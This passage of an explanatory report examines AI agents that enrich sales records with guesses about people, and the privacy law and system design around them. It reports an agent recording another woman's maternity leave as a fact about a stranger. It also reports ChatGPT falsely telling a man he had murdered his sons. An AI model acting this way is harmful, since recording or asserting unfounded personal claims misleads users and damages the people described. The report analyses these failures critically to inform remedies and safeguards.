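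The French company KASPR is closest to an enrichment vendor. It sells a browser extension that shows customers the contact details of people whose LinkedIn profiles they visit, drawn from a database of about 160 million contacts. In December 2024 the CNIL fined it €240,000 for several violations. KASPR had collected details from people who had chosen to show them only to their own contacts. It had notified nobody for about four years and then sent its notices only in English. When people asked where it had found their details, it gave vague answers.

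The CNIL ordered KASPR to stop collecting the hidden details and delete those it had, or to notify everyone affected if it could no longer tell which details had been hidden. It also required KASPR to give people notices they could understand and proper answers about where their data came from.

An enrichment agent does badly by the standards of all three cases. Bisnode had to tell people even though its data came from official registers, so the payroll company can't excuse its silence by saying that the staff page is public. Experian's chain of links worked only where it began with a business that the person dealt with. A parents' group that thanks someone for a cake stall doesn't link to a payroll-software company's privacy notice, so an agent's web research resembles the 5.3 million cases that Experian lost. KASPR shows that a vendor with its own database can be liable as well as the customers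 who use the database.

The best argument for the payroll company is the Experian tribunal's view of the harm. That argument would be fairly convincing for a note about a job title, but much less so for a note about a pregnancy, which a salesperson may mention to the wrong woman.

### The cost of notices, and who would read them

Businesses have two serious objections to telling everyone, and the first is cost. Bisnode's estimate works out at about €1.33 a letter, while Kaplan and colleagues paid Experian 1.5 cents for a person's age. If every purchase of that kind required a letter, postage would cost nearly 90 times as much as the data, and the trade would end.

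The other objection is that people would stop reading the notices. Suppose 200 companies hold a record on Marsh and each writes to her once a year. She would get about four notices a week, nearly all of them about her job title and email address, and would probably delete the one that mattered along with the rest. A company that has only someone's name and employer might also have to look for her address just to notify her.

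The cost argument is weak for sales enrichment, because the payroll company already has Marsh's email address and is about to write to her. It could tell her about the profile in a paragraph at the end of the sales email, at no extra cost. Running IcebergExplorer, the research agent described earlier, cost up to $3 a person, and even mailing a letter would add less than half of that.

The second objection is more convincing. A company may enrich 10,000 leads and email only 500, and many of the other 9,500 would rather not hear from it. That is a reason to keep notices short and send fewer about trivial data, but it doesn't justify keeping quiet about a guess at somebody's health. The objections to Bisnode also show that a substantial minority of people will act on a notice.

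### Asking to see the record

A person who suspects a company has a record on her can ask for a copy under the GDPR's right of access. This gives her much more than a notice does, because it covers the data themselves, including guesses. She can also ask which companies received the data. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled against Austrian Post, which had given a man only the categories of recipient, and held that people are normally entitled to the names.

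In *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023), a man had asked a credit agency for a copy of his data and received a summary. The CJEU held that a copy has to reproduce the data faithfully. According to Wiggin, it added that when a company generates new data from other data, the person needs the context to understand the new data. So if Marsh asked, the payroll company should show her more than the words "recently on maternity leave". She might also need to see the newsletter, so that she could explain that it was about somebody else.

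In February 2025 the court went further in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which assesses people's creditworthiness. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached it, but Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy.

The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she couldn't learn much from it. It might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the disputed material to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

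An agent could tell Marsh that it would have written nothing about maternity leave without the newsletter. But the company can give this explanation only if it kept a record of what the agent read. Asking the model afterwards is a poor substitute, since it may produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the original guess.

The ruling also concerned a decision with a significant effect. The duty to explain the logic applies "at least" to such decisions, and it is unclear how far it extends beyond them. Marsh is entitled to see her "likely to buy" label, but may not be entitled to learn how the agent arrived at it.

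The bigger limit on data requests is that a person has to know which company to ask. She can search for records she doesn't know about only by writing to many companies, which could look suspicious. In *Brillen Rottler*, a 2026 case, a man signed up for a German optician's newsletter, asked for his data 13 days later, and claimed €1,000 when the shop refused. The shop said he made such requests to claim compensation.

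The Court of Justice held that a company can refuse even a first access request if it proves that the person acted abusively. According to Mondaq's *Weaponising access rights*, the company must produce clear evidence, and courts should interpret the exception narrowly. Arthur Cox's *Brillen Rottler* notes that public reports about the person's other claims can count as evidence of abuse if other material supports them. Somebody who writes to 50 companies because she wants to know what they hold is not abusing the right, but a company that would rather not search its records can now argue that she is.

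Under British law, people are also entitled only to what a company can find through a "reasonable and proportionate search". If the other Helen Marsh wrote to the payroll company, it would search for her email address, find nothing, and tell her in good faith that it had no data on her.

### What American law does not require

No general federal law in the United States requires a company to tell people that it has obtained or inferred information about them, though some laws require this for specific uses. One is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which the applicants suing Eightfold rely on, but it doesn't apply to an ordinary sales record.

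State privacy laws mostly require a company to post a general privacy policy on its website and give people rights they can use by making a request. Even California, whose law is among the strictest, has no equivalent of Article 14. A business there normally has to give notice when it collects data, but not if it gets the data from elsewhere and neither sells nor shares it. A registered data broker can instead put a link to its privacy policy in the state's public register. If Marsh lived in California, the payroll company could enrich her record and keep it for years without writing to her.

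The California attorney general advised in a 2022 opinion that people may see the inferences a company has made about them if they ask. The company must disclose what it concluded about a customer's character or preferences for a profile, but it doesn't have to disclose, as an inference, a full postcode it worked out to deliver a parcel, because that isn't used to build a profile. It need not reveal its algorithm, but if it wants to withhold a conclusion as a trade secret, it has to prove that the conclusion is a trade secret.

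The opinion is persuasive but doesn't bind the courts, and it has the same weakness as the European right of access. Marsh can use California's register to find out which brokers exist, but not which of them has a record on her. The register also doesn't list an ordinary software company that runs an agent for its own sales team.

### What people expect, and what they accept

Few people would think to ask what an agent has guessed about them, because they are poor judges of what a model can infer. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, participants recognised the attribute that a text revealed 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, the attribute sales companies most want to know, at 21%. Only 8% recognised the right attribute in all four of their texts, and frequent chatbot users did no better than people who rarely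 used chatbots.

Participants also expected the model to make inferences from the texts that it couldn't make, so they were not simply naive about its abilities. Once they knew the right answer, 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four texts, while 28% were not concerned about any. The texts came from SynthPAI's invented people, and participants might have been more concerned about their own messages.

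In the May 2026 study *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States gave their chat histories to the researchers' software, which listed things a model could infer about them. Each participant then rated about a dozen of these inferences, half that they had chosen themselves and half that the software had flagged as sensitive. They judged 77% of the rated inferences accurate.

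Participants were more curious than upset. Their comfort averaged about 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, though 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Some inferences were wrong, including one that treated a job advert someone had pasted into the chat as a description of that person. Others were right but unwelcome, such as one about gender identity.

Comfort fell sharply when participants imagined other companies using the inferences:

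| Who uses the inference | All inferences | Inferences about relationships |
|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve its conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers, to choose adverts | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Other companies' tools, to take actions for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 |

Participants explained that they had chosen to deal with the platform and got something in return. Marsh has no such arrangement with the payroll company, so she would probably be even less comfortable. Participants also tended to accept inferences that were useful to them, and a note that helps somebody sell to Marsh is not very useful to her.

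Participants were also less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them, which scored 1.74 for comfort, than with intrusive inferences they expected, which scored 3.17. This gives some support for telling people early, although a notice from an unknown company would also surprise them.

Neither study tested how people react to a record that a stranger has compiled about them. Wang and colleagues asked people to imagine putting a text into their own chatbot conversation, and the 2026 study asked users about their own chats. The 2026 study was also small, and its participants were mostly young and familiar with AI, so its averages are a rough guide even for chatbot users.

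### Why companies stay silent

One reason is that a company often has no relationship with the people in its sales database. Amazon could put its "About You" page behind a login that its customers already had, but Marsh has no account with the payroll company. The same problem can arise when people do deal with an organisation. *UK Regulator to Agentic AI Developers and Deployers*, by Kerr-Shaw, Ridgway and colleagues, summarises the ICO's January 2026 report on agents and gives the example of a human resources department that uses an agent to screen CVs from a recruitment database. The applicants may not know about the agent, but the ICO's position is that using one does not change the company's duty to inform them.

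A company may also have no way to reach the person it has profiled. The payroll company can email Marsh, but it has no contact details for the other Helen Marsh and doesn't know that it needs any. Bad identity matching can make a notice harmful, too. If the company wrote to Marsh about "your recent maternity leave", it would reveal another woman's private life to her.

Companies may also be unable to say what their agents inferred. If the software saved "recently on maternity leave" and discarded the newsletter's address, nobody can tell Marsh where the entry came from. The GDPR's preamble lets a company give general information about the origin of data when it can't identify the origin because it used various sources, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14*. An agent that reads twenty pages and keeps no log fits that description quite well, so a company with poor records may have less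 to disclose than a careful one.

The penalties give companies little reason to change. Bisnode's original fine came to less than 4 cents for each person it hadn't told, and notifying them by letter would have cost about 36 times as much. KASPR's fine was about 0.15 cents for each contact in its database. Complying with orders to notify people or delete data can cost more than the fines, and the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a small company that enriches a few thousand leads can reasonably expect that no regulator will look at its database.

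Regulators can act without a complaint. In a case about a Budapest district that had collected residents' data to check who qualified for pandemic aid, the CJEU held that an authority can order a body to erase unlawfully processed data even if nobody has requested the erasure. But the authority first has to find out about the data, and for that it relies heavily on complaints from people who noticed a problem.

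Marsh may have nothing to notice. A job applicant at least knows she got no interview, even if she can't tell why. If Marsh's lead score is too low, she doesn't get a call she wasn't expecting anyway. She would get suspicious if a salesperson congratulated her on the baby, but a more tactful one would read the same entry, wait until January to call, and never mention it.

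## Correcting or deleting a guess

Suppose Helen Marsh finds out about her record because a salesperson congratulates her on the baby, and she asks the payroll company to correct it. The company then has to decide what is wrong with the entry, which is harder for a guess than for a misspelled name.

### What makes a guess inaccurate

A company could defend almost any guess by rewording it as a statement about its model. If a woman isn't pregnant, "She is pregnant" is false, but "Our model rates the chance that she is pregnant at 60%" is still true if the model produced that number, however bad the model is.

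Marsh can see only her own record, so she can't tell whether the 60% was a good estimate. Checking it requires records from a group of people. If the model is calibrated, about 600 of every 1,000 women it rates at 60% are pregnant and about 400 are not, so one woman who isn't pregnant doesn't show that the model is wrong. If ten women picked at random from that group all turned out not to be pregnant, that would be good evidence against the model, because a calibrated one would produce that result about once in 10,000 times (0.4^10).

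The payroll company can't use this defence, because its software dropped the "may" when it saved the entry. "Recently on maternity leave" is a claim about Marsh, and it is false if she took no leave.

### What European law lets people correct

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Companies must take reasonable steps to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purpose they are used for. An old job title is accurate in a list of people who attended a 2023 trade fair but inaccurate in a list of current heads of payroll. Under the *right to rectification*, a person can demand a correction, and the company normally has a month to respond.

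Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked to see his script. In December 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, so the law covers opinions about a person as well as facts. This didn't entitle Nowak to correct his wrong answers, because a script is meant to show what the candidate knew on the day, and a wrong answer shows that accurately. The court gave examples of errors that would justify a correction, such as mixing up two candidates' scripts, losing some of the pages, or recording comments that didn't reflect the examiner's actual assessment.

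Two of these examples closely match the errors in Marsh's record. The agent mixed up two women called Helen Marsh, and the software saved a firmer statement than the model had made. Marsh could complain about either error without showing that the model reasoned badly. *Nowak* would help her much less if the model had drawn a poor conclusion from correct facts about her and the software had saved that conclusion accurately.

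Under guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), an opinion isn't inaccurate just because the person it describes disagrees with it or events later disprove it, as long as the record makes clear that it is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose. If a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis, for example, the patient's file should usually keep both the diagnosis and the later finding. The ICO's guidance on AI asks organisations to label a model's outputs as statistically informed guesses and to record where the data came from and which system made the guess.

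Labeling a guess as an estimate is a good idea, but the label doesn't stop anyone from using the guess. A salesperson who searches for everyone with at least a 50% chance of having a baby gets the same list whether or not the field is called "estimate".

*Deldits*, decided in March 2025, raised the question of proof. According to the CJEU's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), Hungary granted refugee status in 2014 to VP, an Iranian who based his claim on his transgender identity and had medical certificates stating that he was a man. Officials still registered him as female. When he asked them to correct the entry, they wanted evidence of surgery.

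The court again judged accuracy by the purpose of the data. International Law Observer explains that the register's purpose was to identify the refugee, so officials should have recorded the gender he lived in, and the entry was wrong from the start. According to Inside Privacy's *CJEU Rules on Right of Rectification of Gender Identity*, an authority may ask for "relevant and sufficient" evidence of an error but may not demand proof of surgery.

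People can disagree about what a field is supposed to record. EU Law Analysis (2026) describes a later case before Hungary's supreme court in which a woman relied on *Deldits* to change her entry from "male" to "female". She argued that the register's field was for "sex", not "sex at birth". The payroll company would have similar trouble defining "likely to buy", and Marsh can't prove the label wrong until somebody defines it.

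*Deldits* should prevent the payroll company from demanding Marsh's medical records. But she still has to show that she didn't take maternity leave, and the obvious evidence, such as a letter from her employer about her leave, reveals more about her private life than the false entry did. Changing the entry to "Has not been on maternity leave" would make it true, but it would give the payroll company another statement about her that she never wanted it to have.

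She has better options than rectification:

| Request under the GDPR | What Marsh has to show | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Rectify the entry | The entry is inaccurate or incomplete | Correct it or add what is missing |
| Restrict its use | She disputes its accuracy | Store it but mostly not use it while checking |
| Erase it | A legal ground, such as that storing it was unlawful | Delete it, unless an exception applies |
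| Stop direct marketing | Nothing | Stop using her data for marketing, including any profiling for it |

The last request is by far the easiest, because the company can't contest it, whether the guess was true, false or only probable. But it covers only marketing, so a recruiter who found the entry could still try to justify using it.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, of the University of Oxford, argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law gives people some control over the data used to reach a conclusion but little over the conclusion itself. They proposed a new right to cover "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that damage someone's privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify and are used in important decisions.

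Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain three things:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose or decision
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could then challenge an inference as unreasonable. To defend the entry about Marsh's maternity leave, the company would have to justify using a parents' newsletter to learn about a stranger's pregnancy, explain why a software salesman needs to know about it, and justify relying on a match with a 25% chance of being right. It would probably fail on all three. It would also have to give these justifications before running the agent, whereas rectification starts only after Marsh has discovered the entry.

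The third requirement would address the problem of the 60% estimate by making the company test its model, which a person who can see only one record can't do. A model that detected pregnancy perfectly from shopping data could still fail the other two requirements, because even a true conclusion can be none of the company's business.

One objection is that "reasonable" and "acceptable" are vague. A lender may consider postcodes a reasonable basis for predicting who repays, while a borrower from a poor area may not. Until regulators or courts settled such disagreements, companies wouldn't know what they could infer. Companies would also object to revealing how their models work and to the cost of testing them. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal covers only high-risk inferences, which reduces that cost but probably excludes most sales guesses, including "likely to buy".

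The GDPR arguably already contains most of this proposal. It requires processing to be fair, limits data to what is necessary for the purpose, and makes companies assess risky uses in advance. The Court of Justice has moved in the same direction since 2019, with rulings on SCHUFA's scores and on explaining credit assessments. But those rulings help people who have already been refused a loan or a phone contract, and they leave out the most useful part of the proposal, which is making a company justify a guess before anyone acts on it.

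### ChatGPT's false statements about named people

In April 2024, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Austria against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, based on the accuracy principle. ChatGPT kept getting a public figure's date of birth wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date. It could block answers about the man, but that would also have blocked all other information about him.

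The second complaint was about a far worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom noyb (2025) describes as a "regular person" with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. Davies (2025) reports in *OpenAI faces European privacy complaint* that ChatGPT said he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons. Holmen has never been accused of any crime. The answer also included true details, such as his home town, Trondheim. In March 2025 noyb asked the Norwegian data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the statement and adjust the model, and to fine the company.

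The argument that OpenAI can't correct such an error at its source rests on how a language model works. The model has no field labelled "Holmen, criminal record" that an engineer could change. Training produces billions of numbers that together determine which words are likely to follow others, and changing some of them to fix one answer may alter many unrelated answers. The false murder story may not have been in the training data. The model could have generated it because the data contained almost nothing about Holmen and such stories often follow a full name and a town.

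A developer can still change what users see. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after an update let it search the web for people, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*, but noyb and Holmen worry that the false information may remain inside the model. Whether that matters in law depends on a disputed question, which is whether a model contains personal data when it is not producing an answer.

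Neither complaint is known to have produced a decision. The Austrian authority passed its case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European office, and the Irish regulator was still handling it in March 2025. To avoid another transfer, noyb filed the Norwegian complaint against OpenAI's American company.

OpenAI's excuse doesn't apply to the payroll company, because the guess about Marsh's maternity leave is stored in one field of one record. Anyone with access can delete it in seconds, but the agent can put it back just as quickly.

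### Why a deleted guess comes back

Deleting a guess leaves a blank field for the agent to fill again. The newsletter the guess came from is still online, and the agent still has instructions to find something to open a conversation with. If the agent runs every month and has a 20% chance each time of finding the newsletter and accepting it, the chance that the entry returns within a year is 93% (1 − 0.8^12).

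Replacing a guessed value works better than deleting it if the agent fills only blank fields, but not if it also updates existing values. To make a correction last, the company has to store an instruction not to fill that field for that person again, or not to use this newsletter as a source.

A wrong guess can also survive in copies. The call centre's system may have received "recently on maternity leave" months before Marsh complained. The GDPR requires the company to pass a correction on to everyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. But the company has to know where the copies went, and recipients may have passed them on. If the guess came from a broker, deleting it from the CRM leaves it in the broker's file, and the agent can buy it again.

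Marsh might prefer the company to delete everything it holds about her. If it does, it will also delete her objection, and when her name appears on next year's trade-fair list, it will create a new record and have the agent fill it in. To prevent this, the company has to keep a record of her objection and enough information to recognise her.

A do-not-profile list should hold as little as possible, but a name alone isn't enough to identify someone. The country in the earlier example has about 200 women called Helen Marsh, and a list that blocked them all would override the choices of the others. Her work email address identifies her much better, but only until she changes jobs. The list could store a *hash* of the address, which is a code calculated from it. The same address always gives the same code, but nobody can read the address directly from the code. Someone who already has the address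 can compute its hash and look for it on the list. The list needs this to work, but it also means that hashing doesn't make her anonymous.

### California's single request

Deleting broker files one at a time is impractical for most people, even when they have the right to do it. About 150 of some 570 brokers registered in California reported in their latest disclosures that they had received no deletion requests from Californians, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*.

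California's Delete Act, signed in October 2023, replaces those separate requests with one. The state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, opened its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) to the public on January 1, 2026. A request takes less than ten minutes and goes to more than 600 brokers, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). At ten minutes per broker, separate requests would take about 100 hours.

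California's deletion platform, DROP, turns a person's details into hashes. Since August 1, data brokers have had to download these hashes, compare them with hashes of their own records, and delete the records that match. CalPrivacy gives them 45 days to do this. JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live* puts the limit at 90 days, probably because a broker may wait up to 45 days before downloading a new request. The deletion covers inferences about things like income, religion and politics, but not information that the government has made public. Brokers also have to keep lists of deletion requests so that they don't collect or resell the same person's data again.

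Hashes match only if the details behind them are identical. A work email address beginning "Helen.Marsh" and a personal one beginning "hmarsh" have completely different hashes. Adding more details, such as a phone's advertising ID, improves the chance of a match, but errors in a broker's file reduce it. If a match depended on date of birth, a broker with the wrong date could miss the person, so people whose data is wrong would have the hardest time getting it deleted.

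People submitted more than 18,000 requests within 48 hours of the launch, according to JD Supra's *A Compliance Wave is Coming* (2026). Sign-ups passed 300,000 by June, according to CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026), and 500,000 by late August, according to MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026). The August figure is about 1.3% of the state's 39 million people, and it doesn't show how many records brokers deleted. CalPrivacy plans to review the results of the first 90 days, according to Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026), and independent audits begin in 2028.

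DROP wouldn't cover Marsh's record even if she lived in California, because the payroll company keeps the record for its own use and doesn't sell it. DROP could remove the broker's file that the agent consults, but the agent could still read the newsletter.

### Connecticut and the people-search companies

Connecticut passed its own law, *An Act Concerning Consumer Privacy and Protection* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), in May 2026. The state must set up a single deletion request like California's by July 2028, and brokers must start complying that October. Brokers must repeat the deletion at least every 45 days, and they may not keep, use or disclose data about the person that they acquire later. Exceptions include fraud prevention, legal claims and a more generous one for internal research to improve a product.

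Company databases are outside this system too. Ordinary use of a firm's own CRM isn't data brokerage, according to Proskauer's *From Data Brokers to DNA* (2026).

Connecticut also widened people's rights to make requests to individual companies from October 1, 2026. They can have a company delete public information that it has combined into a profile on a public website or offered for sale, along with any inference drawn from that information. They can also see inferences about themselves and correct inaccurate data. These rights don't cover people acting only in their jobs, so a company selling to a head of payroll could again argue that they don't cover Marsh.

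The change threatens people-search websites, which combine public records into profiles of named people that anyone can look up. In September 2026, Spokeo and several similar companies sued Connecticut's attorney general in federal court. They argue that the law singles out companies that publish publicly available material and imposes "draconian penalties" for speech (Steele, 2026, *Spokeo Says Conn. Privacy Law Targets Protected Speech*).

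Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time’s the Charm* puts the penalty under the law's broker rules at $200 per day per consumer for each violation. A broker that ignored requests from 1,000 people for 30 days could owe $6 million.

The companies rely mainly on the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restrictions. A newspaper may print a court record without the defendant's permission, and a website that repeats the record is arguably doing the same thing. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs to doctors, partly because the law targeted particular speakers and messages. A right to delete true information can also harm other people. A dishonest builder could remove a profile that mentions the judgments against him, and a woman might be unable to find her lost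 brother.

The Connecticut Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General's 2025 Enforcement Report* (2026) calls people-search profiles "often extensive, unwanted and inaccurate" and argues that they are very different from the public records behind them. Twenty-two of the consumer complaints in the report, nearly a third, involved companies or data that the old law might have exempted, and many of those were about people-search sites. An address in a property register is public, but somebody has to look it up. A profile that adds relatives, past addresses and a guess at income makes the person easier to find, for a stalker as well as for a long-lost relative.

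The legal outcome may depend on how strictly the court tests the law. Under *strict scrutiny*, the state needs a compelling reason and must restrict as little speech as possible, and few laws survive. *Intermediate scrutiny* requires an important reason and a reasonable fit between the law and its goal. The privacy group EPIC defends a New Jersey law that protects the home addresses of judges and police officers in its brief *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform LLC* (2025). EPIC argues that courts apply at most intermediate scrutiny to commercial disclosures of personal data, and it reads *Sorrell* as a ruling about laws that discriminate between viewpoints.

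*W.Va. Judge Blocks Private Suits Under State's 'Daniel's Law'* (Grande, 2025) reports that in August 2025 a federal judge in West Virginia dismissed five proposed class actions against data brokers after finding a similar law's provision for private lawsuits unconstitutional. That ruling may not apply to Connecticut's law, because Connecticut leaves enforcement to state officials. No decision in Spokeo's case has been reported.

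The companies' argument is strongest for accurate copies of public records and weaker for false statements, which usually get less protection. Guesses are harder to classify because they can be worded as facts or as estimates. If a profile lists a woman as divorced when she isn't, the state can call that a factual error. If the company instead writes "we estimate a 60% chance that she is divorced", it can call that an opinion, which American law protects strongly. Labelling guesses as guesses, which the ICO recommends for honesty, could therefore make them harder to remove in the United States.

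## Ways to build an agent that does not record guesses as facts

Helen Marsh can use the remedies in the previous section only after she discovers the entry. The payroll company and its vendor can act before the entry exists, because they decide what the agent may look for and what the software does with the answer.

### Storing where a value came from

The simplest change is to keep stated and inferred values in separate fields. Marsh's record would have one field for a job title that she or her employer has published and another for a title the agent inferred. A salesperson could then search only the first field when a mistake would be embarrassing. The company would have more fields to maintain, and the benefit would disappear if somebody built a report that used whichever field was filled.

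A label on each value can hold more detail. GraphProfiler, the research system that links guesses to Reddit posts, stores six things for each attribute, according to Khan and colleagues. These are the guess, a confidence score, the type of evidence ("grounded", "weak", "implicit" or "none"), the items the model cited from its network, the posts behind those items, and a short explanation. A sales record could hold something similar. Most of the percentages in this version of Marsh's record are invented:

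| Field and value | Origin | Source and its date | Source is about her | Value is true if so | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role in choosing software: none | Marsh stated it | Website form, March 2026 | 99% | 95% | 94% |
| Job title: Head of Payroll | Her employer stated it | Staff page, 2023 | 99.7% | 47% | 47% |
| Age band: 35–44 | The agent inferred it | LinkedIn profile, undated | 99% | 80% | 79% |
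| Personal context: recently on maternity leave | The agent matched it to her | Newsletter, undated | 25% | 95% | 24% |

The last column multiplies the two before it, which describe different mistakes. The staff page is almost certainly about Marsh but may well be out of date, so the agent should look for a newer page. The newsletter is probably accurate but about someone else, so a newer issue wouldn't help. Attio and VipeCloud offer a single confidence level, which doesn't show whether a value might be out of date or about the wrong person.

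A stored source also prevents double counting. If another program copies the maternity leave entry along with its label, the agent can see that both entries come from one newsletter and count it once. If the company learns that the newsletter is about another woman, it can find and delete every value that relies on it.

A label marking a value as inferred is cheap to store, but connected programs often can't hold it. A cautious company could send inferred values only to programs that can store the label. If its call centre's software can't, the call centre would receive a blank instead of "recently on maternity leave". This doesn't help when a salesperson can see the label but doesn't read it.

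### People's own answers and old values

An agent shouldn't overwrite what a person has told it about herself. If it finds a staff page that contradicts Marsh's "none", it can save the new value beside hers and mark the conflict. However, people's own answers also go out of date. If her employer puts her in charge of payroll software in September, the record will still have her answer from March until somebody asks her again. The rule also keeps false answers, since some people will select "none" to avoid sales calls.

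An expiry date hides or deletes a value that nobody has confirmed for some time. The right period depends on how sure the agent was at the start and how quickly the attribute changes. Suppose a job title is 95% likely to be right when the agent saves it, and the company wants to use only titles that are at least 80% likely to be right. If titles go out of date at 2.1% a month, the rate Coffee gives for business contact details, the probability after *n* months is 0.95 × 0.979^n. The probability drops below 80% just after the eighth month, so the title should expire then.

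An agent should delete a guess such as "likely to buy this quarter" when the quarter ends. An age band goes out of date as the person gets older, so it is better to store an estimated year of birth.

Expiry dates make the company pay for more searches. They also fail if the agent rereads an old staff page and saves the same job title with a new date, so the expiry period has to start from the date of the source.

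### A threshold for writing

If the software accepts blanks, the agent needs a rule for when to leave one. Let *p* be the probability that a value is true. A true value gains the company *G*, a false one costs it *L*, and a blank does neither. On average, writing the value yields:

pG − (1 − p)L

Writing is better than leaving a blank when this is above zero, which means that pG must be greater than (1 − p)L. Moving everything with *p* to one side gives p(L + G) > L, so the agent should write only if:

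p > L / (L + G)

| Cost of a false value, compared with the gain from a true one | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| A quarter as large | 20% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times as large | 80% |
| 20 times as large | 95% |
| 100 times as large | 99% |

The company has to decide how many true entries it would give up to avoid one false entry. It doesn't have to value either outcome separately, because only the ratio matters. The number may be one if the entry is used to choose which of two brochures to send, but twenty seems more reasonable for a field that a recruiter might read.

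According to Inside Privacy, the ICO notes in its January 2026 report on agents that different contexts may need different accuracy thresholds, depending on the risk of harm. It also warns that letting a model look things up doesn't stop it from inventing details.

A high threshold leaves more blanks, including some where the guess would have been right. The rule can also fail even when a company follows it exactly.

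If the agent is overconfident, the company will fill in entries that it should have left blank. Suppose a true entry earns the company £1, a false one costs it £20, and the agent rates its guesses at 98%. The company expects to gain 58p per entry, but if only 80% of the guesses are true, it loses an average of £3.20. This is a realistic worry, because AutoProfiler gave nearly all its guesses one of its top two confidence ratings.

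The company can test the ratings by checking a random sample of highly rated entries by hand. If all 60 entries in a sample are right, the error rate is probably below 5%, because an agent with a 5% error rate would pass this test only 4.6% of the time (0.95^60). This works for job titles, but to check 60 guesses about maternity leave, somebody would have to ask the women themselves.

A second problem is that the company chooses the threshold while other people bear much of the harm. Suppose a correct conversation opener is worth £4 to the payroll company and a wrong one costs it £1 in goodwill. The threshold is then 20%, so an agent that is 25% confident should write "recently on maternity leave". If a wrong remark about a baby also does £75 of harm to the woman who reads it, including that harm raises *L* to £76 and the threshold to 95%. A vendor could set a minimum that customers can't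 lower, but it might lose the customers who want every field filled.

The formula also assumes that only false values do harm. If a true entry harms the person it describes by *H*, its total benefit is G − H. When *H* is larger than *G*, storing the guess does more harm than good even if it is right, so no level of confidence justifies storing it. For example, a woman who hasn't told anyone at work that she is pregnant may suffer more from a correct guess than from a wrong one, because she could deny the wrong one.

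### Attributes to leave alone

For attributes like pregnancy, the company needs to ban storing guesses instead of setting a higher threshold for them. The ICO recommends technical limits on inferring special category data, and a list of forbidden attributes would be one such limit. The software would block any field called "health" or "religion" and discard answers about those attributes before saving them.

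A ban also blocks some useful guesses. For example, Superteams suggests detecting urgency in patients' messages. A strict list would block this, so a clinic would need an exception with its own safeguards.

A list also works much better on named fields than on free text such as Marsh's "personal context". A filter could check what the agent writes there, but it would make mistakes. If 300 of 10,000 entries contained something sensitive, a filter that caught 95% of them and blocked 2% of the others would let 15 sensitive entries through and block 194 harmless ones. It might also miss a hint such as "may appreciate a call outside nursery hours".

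Narrowing the request is simpler. If the company asks for a recent talk, article or company announcement instead of "anything that might help to open a conversation", the agent has less reason to read a parents' newsletter. The salesperson will have fewer personal openers, but Marsh is less likely to be upset by a remark about her conference talk than by one about her family.

### What a citation shows

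GraphProfiler's results show that a guess can be traced to a source and still be wrong. Khan and colleagues could trace 99.1% of its guesses about the invented SynthPAI users to particular posts, but only 86.7% of the guesses were correct, so at least 12% were wrong despite having a citation. For real Reddit users, 98.8% of the guesses were traceable and 84.6% were correct, so at least 14% were wrong despite having a citation.

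The system does prevent one common error, a model inventing its source. The model can cite only numbered items that the program has retrieved from the network, and the program then looks up which posts those items came from. The cited posts therefore exist, but the model may have misunderstood them.

The citations save an auditor a great deal of reading. For the real Reddit users, the system typically cited about 3% of a person's posts, so an auditor would have about a dozen comments to check for someone who had written 450.

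An auditor who reads only those dozen posts, though, will often be unable to tell whether the guess was sound. When Khan and colleagues gave a model only the cited posts, it got the attribute right 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of posts chosen at random. The cited posts clearly contain relevant evidence, but some of the evidence may be spread over posts the system didn't cite.

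Deleting the cited posts doesn't reliably prevent the guess either. In the deletion test described earlier, GraphProfiler was still right 73.3% of the time without the cited posts, compared with 88.3% when an equal number of random posts were removed. Khan and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't compare their network with a simpler system that quotes passages of text, so a vendor might get much of the same benefit without building a network.

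In Marsh's record, a citation can't show that the newsletter is about the right Helen Marsh, but it gives her something specific to dispute.

### Human review before writing

A reviewer could catch the mistake before the software saves it, but reviewing every value takes a lot of time. If an agent fills four fields for each of 10,000 leads and each value takes two minutes to check, the work takes 1,333 hours. Reviewing only the 5% of values with the lowest confidence reduces this to 67 hours, but the reviewer then never sees the mistakes made with high confidence.

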